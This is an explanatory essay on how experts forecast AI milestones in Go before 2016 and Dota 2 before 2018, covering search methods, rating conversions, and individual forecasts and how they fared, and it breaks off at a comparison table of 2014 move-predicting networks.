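# What experts expected of AI in Go before 2016 and Dota 2 before 2018, and what the results taught forecasters

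## Go, Dota 2 and what counts as beating human players

Researchers in the 2010s used Go, an ancient Chinese board game, and Dota 2, a video game for two teams, to test artificial intelligence (AI). In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat a professional Go player without a handicap. In April 2019 OpenAI Five, a program from the San Francisco company OpenAI, beat the reigning world champions at Dota 2. People now often cite both results as evidence that experts underestimate AI. Testing that claim requires care because "beating humans" can mean several different events, which happened years apart in both games.

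### Go, and why chess methods failed at it

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19 by 19 grid. Stones don't move once placed, but a player can capture the opponent's stones by surrounding them. The player who surrounds more of the board wins. Black goes first, so in an even game White gets a few points, called komi, as compensation. Beginners usually start on a 9 by 9 board, where programs caught up with professionals years before they did on the full board.

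By 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, programmers had a standard method for playing chess. As *Go-bot, go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) describes it, the program lists its possible moves, the replies to each, the replies to those, and so on, forming a branching tree. It drops lines that involve obviously bad play and scores the positions where it has to stop, largely by adding up the value of the pieces each side has left.

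The number of possible move sequences grows far faster in Go than in chess. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives chess about 35 legal moves per turn and 80 turns per game, and Go about 250 moves and 150 turns. That makes roughly 35<sup>80</sup>, or 10<sup>123</sup>, possible sequences in chess and 250<sup>150</sup>, or 10<sup>360</sup>, in Go. (Schaeffer and his co-authors use different counts, with 40 moves per turn in chess and up to about 350 turns in a Go game.) No computer can search either game to the end, so these totals matter less than the work needed to look a little further ahead. Looking four turns ahead involves about 1.5 million sequences in chess and nearly 4 billion in Go.

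A chess program can stop searching early because it can use a rough score to judge the position. Go has no such simple score. All stones are alike, and their worth depends on which groups will survive a fight that may last another hundred moves. Schaeffer and colleagues call scoring positions the bigger of the two problems, and Silver and colleagues report that the field believed scoring Go positions well enough for search was intractable.

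### Search and learning methods

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) avoids the scoring problem by simulating the rest of the game. From a given position, the computer plays random or nearly random moves for both sides until the game ends. It repeats this many thousands of times and uses the share of wins as the position's score. Rémi Coulom, the French developer of the Go program Crazy Stone, introduced the method in 2006.

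In each round, the program descends the existing tree to some position, plays the game out from there, passes the result back up to every position along the path, and adds a new position to the tree. Later rounds go mostly to moves that have done well so far, but some go to moves that have hardly been tried. At the end, the program usually picks the move with the most wins, even if another has a higher win rate, because 65,000 wins in 100,000 trials is more reliable evidence than 7 in 10.

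AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two neural networks, which are functions with millions of numbers adjusted during training. The policy network takes a board position and gives each legal move a probability, so that the search can concentrate on a few likely moves out of the 250. The value network takes a position and estimates who will win, which provided the score that Go had lacked. Silver and colleagues found that evaluating a position once with the value network was nearly as accurate as playing games out from it with their strongest policy network, and took 15,000 times less computation.

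Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The program acts and receives a reward, which in Go is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and an algorithm then makes the actions that led to reward more likely. Silver and Hassabis (2016) explain in *AlphaGo* that DeepMind needed it because the aim was to beat the best players, and a network trained only on human games can at best mimic them.

In self-play, a program trains against copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. DeepMind picked AlphaGo's training opponents at random from earlier versions of the program, because a program that plays only against its latest version may learn to beat that opponent but few others.

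### Dota 2

The company Valve released Dota 2 in 2013. Two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a square map. Each player controls one "hero" with its own abilities and gathers gold to make it stronger. A team wins by destroying the main building in the enemy base. Everyone acts at once, in real time, and a team can see only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. A game takes about 45 minutes.

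Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that OpenAI Five chose an action on every fourth frame, about 20,000 times a game, each time from between 8,000 and 80,000 options. It also had to guess what hidden opponents were doing, which chess and Go do not require.

The length of Dota 2 games seemed to call for new methods, because when the reward comes after 20,000 choices, it is hard to tell which of them led to it. OpenAI (2018) wrote that reinforcement learning researchers, including its own, had generally believed that such long games would require fundamental advances, such as hierarchical reinforcement learning, which plans in long sub-tasks as well as single actions. But OpenAI Five learned by self-play with a scaled-up version of an existing algorithm.

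### Ranks, handicap stones and Elo ratings

Go learners have kyu ranks, which count down from about 30 for a beginner to 1. Strong amateurs have dan ranks, which count up from 1 to about 7. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan, and a 2-dan professional is far stronger than a 2-dan amateur.

When players of different strength meet, the weaker one takes Black and starts with extra stones on the board. One handicap stone makes up for about one amateur rank, so a 3-kyu player gives a 7-kyu player four stones. Professional ranks lie much closer together. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, on computer-go.info, puts results from nearly thirty years on one scale and counts each professional rank as a third of a stone. On that scale, a 1-dan professional equals an amateur of 6⅓ dan, a 9-dan professional equals an amateur of 9 dan, and a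 handicap of *n* stones is worth *n* − ½.

In March 2014 Crazy Stone beat the 9-dan professional Norimoto Yoda with four handicap stones. That converts to a rough rank of 9 − 3½, or between amateur 5 and 6 dan. But one game is weak evidence, and at the same event Yoda beat Zen, Crazy Stone's main rival, at the same handicap.

Ranks on KGS, an internet Go server where programs could play anyone, are based on more games, and before 2016 they were the usual public measure of a program's strength. KGS's *Rating System Math* explains how they are calculated. The server assumes that player A beats player B with probability 1 / (1 + e<sup>k(R<sub>B</sub> − R<sub>A</sub>)</sup>), where R<sub>A</sub> and R<sub>B</sub> are their ranks and k varies with the players' strength. It lowers White's rank by one for each handicap stone. It then finds the rank that makes all of a player's results most probable,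 weighting older games differently from newer ones.

Elo ratings, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess, follow the same curve in other units. If A has rating R<sub>A</sub> and B has rating R<sub>B</sub>, A's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a win, is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Inverting the formula gives the rating gap that a score of E implies: 400 × log<sub>10</sub>(E / (1 − E)). A player who scores 63% against another is ahead by 400 × log<sub>10</sub>(0.63 / 0.37), or about 92 points. The lecturer in the University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024) treats the base of ten as a way to make the numbers look cleaner, since any other base gives the same curve once the units change.

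A gap of 230 points gives the higher-rated player a 79% chance of winning, which Silver and colleagues equate with roughly one amateur dan on KGS. Those 92 points would then be two fifths of a rank. Ratings are meaningful only within the pool of players that produced them. They also reduce strength to a single number, which implies that a player who beats the best must also beat everyone else.

### Milestones that forecasts blur

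A forecast's milestone is the exact event it is about. Seven milestones matter for these two games. The Go results below come from computer-go.info, which lists matches between people and programs, and the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs*. The Dota 2 results come from OpenAI.

| Milestone | Result | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Go: beat a professional with a handicap | MoGo beats an 8-dan professional with nine stones | 2008 |
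| Go: beat any professional on even terms | AlphaGo beats Fan Hui, 2 dan, 5–0 | October 2015 |
| Go: beat the best player in a match | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, 9 dan, 4–1 | March 2016 |
| Go: be reliably stronger than everyone | Later programs fail in tests | Unmet in 2022 and 2024 |
| Dota 2: one against one | OpenAI's solo program beats top professionals | August 2017 |
| Dota 2: five against five, restricted | OpenAI Five beats the world champions, OG, 2–0 | April 2019 |
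| Dota 2: the full game | OpenAI Five never played it | None |

A handicap win shows little more than a program's minimum strength. By the conversion above, a player needs to be on the border between kyu and dan to beat an 8-dan professional with a nine-stone handicap. MoGo's opponent estimated its strength at amateur 2 to 3 dan.

Even "on even terms" is ambiguous, because it doesn't specify the size of the board. In August 2009 Fuego, a program from Schaeffer's group at the University of Alberta, beat the 9-dan professional Chou Chun-hsun without a handicap, but on the small board. In 2014 Coulom was asked when a machine would win without a handicap, and he guessed that it might take another ten years. The question didn't specify the opponent or the number of games.

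It matters a great deal which human a program beats. Fan Hui ranked seven professional grades below Lee Sedol, a gap of about 2⅓ stones. At 230 Elo points per stone, that is about 540 points, which means the weaker player would be expected to win about 4% of games. The estimate is crude because it applies an amateur scale to professionals, but it shows how much was left to prove after AlphaGo beat Fan in October 2015. Silver and Hassabis treated beating Fan and beating Lee as separate milestones at the time, and announced the match with Lee as AlphaGo's next challenge.

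Winning a match also doesn't show that a program is reliably stronger than everyone, because opponents can study it. The website computer-go.info describes an early case. In 1995 two of three inseis (trainee professionals, about amateur 6 dan) lost to the program HandTalk after giving it 13 stones. Three years later Jean-loup Gailly, a much weaker player at amateur 5 kyu, gave it 20 stones and won. He may have faced a weaker commercial version, but he had also played many games looking for its weaknesses. The site's compiler thought programs that used Monte Carlo methods were harder to exploit this way because their play is partly random, but that it was still possible.

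Far stronger programs turned out to be beatable too. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes training programs to find ways of beating KataGo, which top professionals normally cannot beat. One method was simple enough for a person to copy. The attacker loosely surrounds a closed loop of the program's stones, while securing enough of the rest of the board for capturing the loop to decide the game. The program responds too late to save the stones. A Go expert on the research team beat KataGo this way and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the KGS Go server. He also beat that program after giving it nine handicap stones.

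KataGo's developer later added positions from such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) found that a retrained attacking program still won 56% of its games against an updated KataGo, even when KataGo searched very deeply.

In Dota 2, what counts as beating human players is unclear mostly because the rules varied. OpenAI itself described the one-against-one game of 2017 as a "much-simpler solo variant", without teammates to coordinate. The word "restricted" also describes more than one version of the game. In June 2018 OpenAI Five played without wards and Roshan, which OpenAI called central to professional play. By April 2019 those limits had gone, but the program still supported only 17 of the 117 heroes and none of the items that let a player control several units at once. Top professionals play the full game, in which teams draft from every hero.

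Berner and colleagues also conceded that one showmatch against the champions does not prove that a program can handle everything human players might try. They opened OpenAI Five to the public for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, counting as wins the games that the human side abandoned, and 29 of 3,193 teams beat it.

Suppose someone had predicted in early 2017 that a program would beat the world's best Dota 2 players before the end of 2018. The forecast would have come true sixteen months early for one-on-one play, missed by less than four months for the restricted five-player game, and been wrong for the full game.

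## Go forecasts from 1997 to 2010

### The hundred-year forecast

The best-known forecast about computer Go dates from July 1997, two months after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. In The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game*, Piet Hut guessed that a computer might take a hundred years to beat humans at Go, "maybe even longer". As evidence, he said that a reasonably intelligent person could learn the game and beat every existing program within a few months.

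Hut was an astrophysicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and a fan of Go, but people now often retell his forecast as the view of AI experts. Some who repeated it left out his name. The blog post *Notch one more for computers* quotes a magazine writer who attributed it only to the newspaper. In 2016 the reporter who had interviewed Hut called his forecast "the prevailing wisdom" of 1997, in an article that the Deccan Herald reprinted. Hut told the reporter, "I was way off, clearly, with my prediction."

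The 1997 article offers little evidence that this view was common among people who worked on Go programs. Those it quotes explained why the game was hard, but none gave a date. Much of the pessimism came from the reporter, who joked that programmers hoped the Ing Foundation of Taiwan would extend its $1.4 million prize by "another century or two". The reporter said the prize was for beating a human champion, but according to computer-go.info, a program could win it by beating inseis, the trainee professionals, without a handicap. Programs were still far from doing so when the sponsorship ended after the 2001 tournament, having won only the smaller prizes for games with handicaps of 11 stones or more.

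In 1997, bettors on the Foresight Exchange, a play-money betting site for future events, were much more optimistic than Hut. In August, the price of a claim that a computer would become Go champion before 2020 implied a chance of about 60%, as Hal Finney reported in *Computers and games* (1997). That price meant the bettors thought this more likely than not to happen by then, though Finney took it as a sign that they didn't expect it soon. Play-money bets are weak evidence of what anyone believed, but they are better evidence of a general view than one astrophysicist's guess.

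### David Levy and the knowledge problem

David Levy, a former Scottish chess champion who spent most of his adult life working on game-playing programs, had a much stronger claim to expertise. In 1968 he bet two AI researchers £500 that no computer would beat him in a chess match within ten years. He won, and then won a second bet covering five more years. By his own account, he later predicted that a program would first beat a reigning world chess champion in 1997.

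Since the mid-1990s, Levy had been telling people that a Go program would reach world champion level around 2035. He explained why in *The Games Computers Play*, published by HuffPost UK in February 2016. Go has far more possible moves than chess, but he thought it mattered more that strong Go players often cannot explain why one move is best, or why one position is better than another and by how much. They may say that a side has "better shape" but be unable to define shape for a programmer. Levy reasoned that programmers could hardly make rapid progress if they couldn't get this knowledge from expert players.

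Go programmers in the 1990s generally built human knowledge of the game into their programs. The American engineer David Fotland had given his program, Many Faces of Go, about 1,100 patterns that each suggested moves, and some 200 strategic notions such as attacking a weak group. The program used them to narrow about 200 possible moves to five or ten. Fotland told the New York Times in 1997 that brute-force search was worthless for Go and that a program had to "play smart like a person".

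Levy's argument depends on the program getting its knowledge from a programmer. A program could instead learn by itself. In a 2002 interview, which the forum user fireproof quoted in *15 years ago*, Fotland said that this was the only way to write a strong Go program in the long run, but that "no one knows how to do that yet". AlphaGo learned from expert players' moves, which reflected knowledge the players could not put into words, and then from games against itself.

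After AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui but before it played Lee Sedol, Levy wrote, "Well, I was wrong." The date he had forecast was about 19 years too late. He blamed the error on not foreseeing that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, would take up Go. But programmers had weakened his reasoning ten years earlier, when they found a method that needed much less expert knowledge.

### What Monte Carlo tree search changed in 2006

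By 2006 progress in computer Go had slowed. Processors were doubling in speed about every two years, but according to computer-go.info, this did little for the best Go programs because their algorithms barely improved with more computing power. Checking the same list of patterns faster doesn't help a program that has misjudged which groups will survive.

MCTS did benefit from faster machines. More simulated games make each estimate more reliable, and they let the tree grow deeper along the promising lines. Besides Coulom's work, the main advance of 2006 was a paper by Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári, *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, which gave a rule for dividing the simulations among the moves. In its usual form, the program tries next whichever move has the highest value of

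$$\frac{w}{n} + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

Here *n* is the number of simulations in which the program has tried the move, *w* is how many of those it won, *N* is the total number of simulations from the position, and *c* is a constant. The first term favours moves that have done well. The second is a bonus that is larger for moves the program has tried less. After 1,000 simulations, a move with 10 trials gets a bonus of 0.83*c*, and one with 500 trials gets 0.12*c*. A good move that loses its first few simulations will therefore get another chance. This version of MCTS is called UCT.

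French researchers built MoGo on a closely related algorithm. By October 2007, MoGo and Crazy Stone were ranked 2 to 3 kyu on KGS. Fotland thought Many Faces, after decades of work, would be around 4 to 6 kyu. He expected the new programs to improve much faster than traditional ones because they could use more computing power.

Go knowledge was still useful in programs that used MCTS. MoGo used a few patterns and rules of thumb in its simulated games, and its later rival Zen used many more. But programmers no longer had to explain what makes a position good, the step Levy thought would delay them.

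### Hsu's case for brute force

Feng-hsiung Hsu, a Deep Blue designer who had moved to Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, made the most detailed argument for an early date, though he rejected the new method. In *Cracking Go* (IEEE Spectrum, October 2007), he argued that a world-champion-level Go machine could be built within ten years using the same brute-force search that had worked in chess.

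Hsu thought Go programmers were repeating a mistake made by early chess researchers. Until the late 1970s, most of those researchers wanted programs to consider only the moves a thoughtful human would, and progress was poor. Chess programs improved when programmers let them search every sequence of moves to a fixed depth. Each extra turn of lookahead then added 200 to 300 rating points.

He then had to show that a computer could search deeply enough in Go. Deep Blue typically looked 12 turns ahead. Doing the same in Go, with 200 moves to choose from at each turn, would mean searching 200<sup>12</sup>, or about 4 × 10<sup>27</sup>, sequences. Alpha-beta pruning lets a program skip many of these by dropping a move as soon as it finds a reply that makes the move worse than an alternative. At best, this reduces the number of sequences to its square root, 200<sup>6</sup>, or about 6 × 10<sup>13</sup>.

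Null-move pruning reduces the search further by testing what happens if a player passes and the opponent moves twice in a row. If the player is still well ahead after a short search, the program stops examining that line. Hsu estimated that alpha-beta and null-move pruning together reduce the number of positions to its fourth root. That would leave 200<sup>3</sup>, or 8 million, fewer than the roughly 3 billion that alpha-beta pruning alone leaves in chess.

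The remaining problem was scoring the positions at the end of each line of play. Hsu estimated that determining whether one group of stones would live or die could require searching between 1,000 and a million positions. A board may have ten or more such groups, and they affect each other. He hoped to reduce the computation by storing the results of local fights and reusing them until a nearby move changed the situation. Scoring a position might then take no more than a million steps.

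Faster hardware would provide the computation for those steps. Hsu thought a single modern chip could be 100 times as fast as all of Deep Blue. Combining 480 such chips would give at least another factor of 100, and ten years of progress in chipmaking would give a further factor of 100. Together, these would make a machine a million times as fast as Deep Blue. It could search as many positions as Deep Blue and use a million times as much computation to score each one.

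Go programmers mostly disliked the plan. Joshua Shriver (2007), in *Former Deep Blue Research working on Go*, drew attention to the article on a mailing list called computer-go, where many Go programmers discussed their work. Erik van der Werf and Magnus Persson replied that they had already tried null-move pruning in Go. Van der Werf's program searched far fewer positions but consistently played worse, and Persson's searched deeper without getting any stronger. Don Dailey, another programmer on the list, suggested that the shortened search misses threats in Go because they can take many moves to develop. Eric Boesch pointed out that a top chess programmer and a successful Go programmer had already built a chess-style Go program together that was about 600 Elo points below the best on the small board.

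Scoring was the other weak point. Hsu wrote that a program has to look several moves ahead to tell whether a stone is safe. Numenware's *Can the Game of Go Be Cracked by Brute Force?* objected that this can be as hard as the original problem, and that the stored results would depend on each other in complicated ways.

Members of the list were most scornful of Hsu's "hunch" that Monte Carlo methods wouldn't play a significant role in beating the best humans on the full board. One wrote that Hsu lost credibility with it, though another, Steve Uurtamo, agreed with him. The hunch proved wrong, since AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search. Hsu had planned to examine a million times more positions than Deep Blue, but Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer against Fan Hui than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

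But Hsu was right about the date. His ten years ran until October 2017, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016. He deserves some credit for expecting that researchers could overcome Go's difficulty within a decade if they put enough effort and hardware into it. He deserves much less for the reasoning behind that forecast, since AlphaGo worked differently from how he expected. Dailey correctly picked MCTS as the best way forward, but that didn't lead him to a good date, as his hunch was that no program would beat the top human for "a few decades".

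Dailey and Uurtamo also disagreed about how far MCTS would scale, which mattered more for later forecasts. Dailey said that each doubling of speed had so far brought a nearly constant gain in Elo rating, and he saw no reason for that to stop. He noted that people had predicted for decades that chess programs would stop improving, but the programs never had. Uurtamo replied that the tests covered only weak programs, and that almost any curve looks straight over a short enough stretch. He thought programs needed to improve by about another 15 stones to beat the best humans.

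### Bob Hearn's 32 years

A match ten months later gave people a way to estimate a date from this scaling. On August 7, 2008, at the US Go Congress, MoGo received nine handicap stones and beat the 8-dan professional Myungwan Kim while running on a supercomputer with 800 processor cores. It won by 1.5 points, according to American Go E-Journal's *Special U.S. Go Congress Edition* (2008). Bob Hearn, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College and a ranked Go player, was in the audience. He wrote that most people there had assumed the computer would be "slaughtered, as usual", in a report reproduced in Boylston Chess Club's *Computer beats pro at US Go Congress* (2008).

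One of MoGo's programmers mentioned afterwards that doubling the program's computation let it win 63% of games against its previous self, and that this had held so far as they added power. Hearn worked out what that implied and asked the computer-go list to tell him where he was wrong:

1. A 63% win rate is worth about half a stone, so one stone takes two doublings, or four times the computation.
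2. Under Moore's law, the trend of chips doubling in power about every two years, a fourfold increase takes about four years.
3. Kim thought that a game with eight handicap stones would be hard for him, which suggests that MoGo was about eight stones weaker.
4. Eight stones at four years each take 32 years.

The computation needed would grow by a factor of 4<sup>8</sup>, or 65,536. A supercomputer comparable to MoGo's would therefore match Kim in about 2040.

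The answer depends heavily on the inputs. Hearn's figure of half a stone is slightly high, since a 63% win rate is worth about two fifths of a stone. The eight-stone gap is also uncertain. Kim himself estimated MoGo's strength at amateur 2 or 3 dan, and an 8-dan professional equals an amateur of 8⅔ dan on computer-go.info's scale, so the gap would be about six or seven stones.

| Assumption | Growth in computation | Years |
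|---|---|---|
| Hearn's original figures | 65,536 times | 32 |
| Chips double every 18 months | 65,536 times | 24 |
| Each doubling is worth two fifths of a stone | About 1 million times | 40 |
| MoGo is 5⅔ to 6⅔ stones behind | About 2,600 to 10,300 times | 23 to 27 |

None of these changes brings the date anywhere near 2016. The larger errors were in what Hearn held fixed.

Hearn's calculation assumes that Go programs would get more computing power only as chips got cheaper, not through higher spending. But the largest computers in 2008 already had between 65,000 and 128,000 processors, roughly 80 to 160 times as many as MoGo used. If MoGo could have used them all efficiently, which is a big assumption, access to one of these machines would have immediately made it a little over three stones stronger. Under Hearn's assumption, that gain would have taken 13 to 15 years.

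The calculation also assumes that algorithms don't improve. Hearn acknowledged this, and guessed that better Monte Carlo methods might shorten the wait by a decade. He also warned that the wait could be longer, because the 63% came from games against a weaker copy of MoGo and gains against other opponents might be smaller. Zen's progress on KGS suggests that the calculation left out a lot. *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012) gives Zen's rank as 1 dan in 2009 and 5 dan in 2012, while Computer-go.info lists it as already 3 dan in 2009. Even starting from 3 dan, Zen gained two ranks in three years, compared with three quarters of a rank at Hearn's rate. Some of the gain may have come from better hardware, since Zen's author ran it on several machines, but programmers were also improving the algorithm.

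Hearn didn't quite believe his own result, calling 32 years "a surprisingly long time" and writing that ten seemed intuitively reasonable. Someone on the list agreed with his intuition, replying that MoGo's team had nearly obtained a machine with 3,000 cores for the match, that growing interest in Go might bring larger machines, and that new methods would emerge within ten years. Together these should bring the wait to "something closer to ten, not 32 years". Hearn later posted the calculation again before a scientific talk and asked two separate questions: when a program would beat any professional, and when it would routinely beat the best. Someone who replied to that message expected professional-level programs within 20 years.

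AlphaGo beat its first professional seven years after the MoGo match. DeepMind had both things the calculation left out, a better algorithm and access to Google's computers. Hearn's intuition was about right, but his trend extrapolation was off by a quarter of a century. The extrapolation covered only one source of progress, and he knew of others he couldn't measure. His case doesn't show that intuition is the better guide, since Levy's forecast of 2035 was also largely intuition.

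### The Tromp–Cook bet

Forecasters in this period also erred by expecting too much. In 1997 Darren Cook, a British software developer living in Tokyo, asked Go programmers and others when a program would first reach 1 dan (shodan). John Tromp, a Dutch computer scientist ranked 1 kyu, thought the answers were too optimistic. He bet Cook $1,000 that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011.

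They left the match until the last four days of December 2010, at the London Open Go Tournament, and cut it to at most seven games. The original terms let Cook use any hardware he could bring to the site. They later set a limit of about $5,000, and then agreed that he could connect to a remote computer after the first two games. Zen was probably the strongest program available, but its author didn't want it to take part. Cook used Many Faces of Go, which Fotland had by then rebuilt around MCTS.

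Of 36 voters in a poll in the Go forum thread *The Shodan Go Bet*, 22 expected Tromp to win and 7 expected the computer to win. Tromp won all four games played. He was by then a European 2 dan, so the program had to beat a player about two ranks stronger than he had been when he offered the bet in 1997.

In January 2012 Tromp played a best-of-five rematch over the internet, this time against Zen. Zen then had a KGS rank of 4 to 5 dan, according to American Go E-Journal's *John Tromp Faces a New Challenger in Shodan Go Bet Rerun* (2012). Zen won 3–1, about a year after the bet had expired.

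Tromp had set his deadline almost 14 years ahead and won with a year to spare. It is less clear whether he was right about Cook's original question. Zen had reached at least 1 dan on KGS in 2009, before the deadline, but the bet required a program to win a match against Tromp himself, who kept improving and could use a program's familiar mistakes to avoid losing.

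## Go forecasts from 2011 to October 2015

### Zen's climb and the stall after 2012

When Zen beat Tromp in January 2012, it had been improving quickly on KGS. In August 2010 it had become the first program to hold a 3 dan rank there consistently, and by June 2011 it was holding 5 dan, according to yoyoma's post *Computers reach 5d on KGS* on the Go forum Life in 19x19. It reached 6 dan in March 2012 and won 62% of 58 rated games at that rank, according to yoyoma (2012) in *Computers reach 6d on KGS*.

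Zen earned these ranks in fast games, with about 15 seconds a move, which gives a person little time to work out how a fight will go. yoyoma thought programs typically lost about one rank when players had half an hour each. The version that reached 5 dan ran on six linked computers with 26 processor cores in total. Its developers rated it 5 dan in fast games and 4 dan in longer ones.

When Zen reached 6 dan, yoyoma asked the forum how long a program would take to hold 7 dan. Of 27 voters, 22 said less than two years and another two said less than three. Progress stalled around the time of the poll, and Zen took nearly four years, reaching 7 dan in January 2016, reportedly after its developers added neural networks. Nobody had voted for the option that covered that date. Some members may have been correcting an earlier mistake. One of them, hyperpape, recalled that many had once expected programs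 to reach the dan ranks and then stall, "but it just hasn't happened".

Games against professionals followed the same course. According to computer-go.info, Zen beat the 9-dan professional Masaki Takemiya on March 17, 2012, with five handicap stones and then with four. Three years later, programs still needed four stones to beat a top professional. Crazy Stone beat the 9-dan Yoshio Ishida with four stones in March 2013, but Zen lost to him the same day at the same handicap, according to *Densei matches*. Crazy Stone's win over Yoda followed in 2014. In March 2015, Crazy Stone lost to Cho Chikun, another 9-dan, with three stones, while a newer program, DolBaram, beat him with four. Zen also lost that year with three stones to Miori Shimosaka, only a 2-dan professional.

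By the site's usual conversion, beating a 9-dan professional with a three-stone handicap would have implied a strength of 6½ dan, one rank higher than the four-stone wins implied. The best programs were therefore about three stones weaker than the best players.

Games without a handicap against strong amateurs avoid that conversion. In 2014 Crazy Stone, one of the two best public programs, played a best-of-five match with an hour each plus overtime and lost 3–1 to Franz-Josef Dickhut, a German amateur 6 dan. Dickhut beat Zen by the same score in 2015. On the European rating list, he stood 222 points, or about two amateur ranks, below Fan Hui, whom AlphaGo beat 5–0 a year after Crazy Stone's loss.

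### Yamashita's trend and the expected ceiling

In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the Go program Aya, extrapolated the trend in program strength and predicted superhuman play in four years. A simple version of the calculation gives the same date, since Zen would have reached 9 dan in 2015 by gaining one rank a year from 5 dan. Forum members considered a KGS 9 dan close to professional strength.

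Yamashita's date was about a year early if beating Lee Sedol in March 2016 counts as superhuman play. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) puts superhuman play in 2017, which would make his date two years early. But progress soon slowed from the trend he had extended. Programs were at 5 dan in mid-2011 and still at 6 dan in early 2015, a gain of about one rank every three and a half years. A forecaster who extended that rate in early 2015 would have expected three more ranks to take until about 2026.

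Some programmers had expected such a slowdown. After Zen's games against Takemiya, the German mathematician Ingo Althöfer asked in *Provocative Question* when a professional would first need a handicap against a program. He wrote that one or two years earlier several MCTS programmers, whom he didn't name, had expected the method to hit "some threshold rather soon". Althöfer had believed them, but after Zen's results he was unsure what to expect: "The heavens for computer go seem to be open."

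The argument that MCTS would hit a ceiling was based on how it samples games. In yoyoma's 2012 thread, hyperpape gave the example of a move by the Japanese champion Sakata whose value becomes clear only after a sequence of 21 moves. If the simulated players find each correct move half the time, they will play the whole sequence about once in 2 million games. In nearly all the other games, one of the players makes a mistake early, and the move looks bad. The search tree can find the sequence in principle, but only if the first few steps win enough simulated games for the program to keep exploring them.

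A member called gowan told Althöfer that programs would need a new approach to play like a solid professional, because nobody had found a good way to evaluate positions. Marco Wiering and Martijn van Otterlo's 2012 book on reinforcement learning also said that such methods could hardly be used well for Go, because the value of a position was so difficult to represent and learn. The book called for methods that could learn these values accurately and still compute them quickly, which AlphaGo's value network did three years later. Identifying what was missing was not enough to predict when it would arrive, because it was unclear how hard it would be to build.

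Most of those in Althöfer's thread who gave dates chose ones five to ten years away. Laman, a KGS 1 dan, guessed that a program would first beat a professional on even terms in about ten years. Another member expected the strongest humans to need a two-stone handicap in perhaps ten years, but thought they would probably never lose with that handicap.

### Coulom's "maybe ten years"

Coulom made the most often cited forecast from this period in March 2014, just after Crazy Stone beat Yoda. A Wired reporter asked him when a machine would win without a handicap, and he replied, "I think maybe ten years. But I do not like to make predictions." The article appeared in May, and the blog post *The Mystery of Go* (2014) reproduces the passage.

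Coulom gave no reasons for his guess of ten years, but it is close to the rate at which programs improved. Crazy Stone was 3½ stones weaker than a 9-dan professional, so it would have had to gain about one stone every three years, slightly faster than the public programs improved between 2012 and 2016. Ten years was a reasonable forecast of what one or two programmers could do by refining MCTS.

It also depends on whom the machine had to beat. On computer-go.info's scale, a 1-dan professional was less than one stone stronger than Crazy Stone. If programs improved by one stone every three years, they would have caught up with the weakest professionals by about 2016. Coulom had just watched a game against Yoda, a 9-dan, and may well have had players of that strength in mind.

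The Wired reporter thought ten years might be too optimistic. Will Lockhart, who directed a documentary about Go, said that people who understood how well professionals played weren't sure computers would ever match them. Some research also seemed to point to another barrier. Michael Harré, a cognitive scientist at the University of Sydney, had found that players' moves in a given local position became more predictable as the players got stronger, then less predictable as they neared professional level. Harré's best guess was that professionals were taking more account of the rest of the board. If so, a program that had learned local patterns might stop improving at about the strength programs had already reached.

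Two readers of the blog post came closer to what would happen. One also guessed ten years, but said the timing was hard to predict because Go research had such a small budget. The other, Alex Lamb, asked whether anyone had tried combining deep neural networks with reinforcement learning, as researchers had already done for other games. This closely described what DeepMind would do, but Lamb added that the approach wouldn't match the best existing programs.

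The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a similar date in *Superintelligence*, also published in 2014. He noted that Zen had reached 6 dan in fast games and that programs had been improving by about one dan a year. If this continued, he wrote, they might beat the human world champion in about a decade. But the conversion above puts the champion only about three ranks ahead, so the stated rate, taken literally, implied a win in 2015. Bostrom may have thought the gap was wider, since ranks measure strength poorly near the top.

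In July 2014 Schaeffer and his co-authors, who had built Fuego, wrote that progress had slowed over the past few years, but that programs would "eventually" play as well as the best humans. They gave no date. They hoped to reach that level by adding a little more Go knowledge to the random games of MCTS. They were less hopeful about learning. They reported that some programs had tried to learn through self-play in contests where a program receives only the rules of an unfamiliar game, and that this had not proved effective. AlphaGo, which relied heavily on self-play, beat Fan in October 2015.

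### The move-predicting networks of December 2014

In December 2014, two teams showed within days of each other that a neural network could play respectable Go without looking ahead. This was the clearest warning that Go programs might soon improve faster than forecasters expected.

Both used convolutional networks, which had recently transformed image recognition. Such a network slides small filters over the board, each covering perhaps 5 by 5 intersections and responding strongly to one arrangement of stones. Because the network applies the same filter everywhere, it can recognise a pattern in one corner after learning it in another. Each later layer applies filters to the results of the one before, so it takes in a larger area of the board. With nine layers of 3 by 3 filters, the output at the centre point can depend on every stone on the board.

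Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey at the University of Edinburgh trained an eight-layer network on almost 15 million positions from games between experts. American Go E-Journal's *Scottish Neural Network Takes Computer Go to Next Level* (2014) reported that the network learned to predict the expert's next move up to 44% of the time. To play a game, it simply chose the move it predicted an expert was most likely to make.

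Chris Maddison, Aja Huang, Ilya Sutskever and David Silver, a team that included DeepMind researchers, then trained a 12-layer network that predicted 55% of expert moves. In their abstract, quoted in *Neural networks trained on expert Go games*, they wrote that the network matched an MCTS program that simulated a million positions per move.

| | Clark and Storkey | Maddison and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
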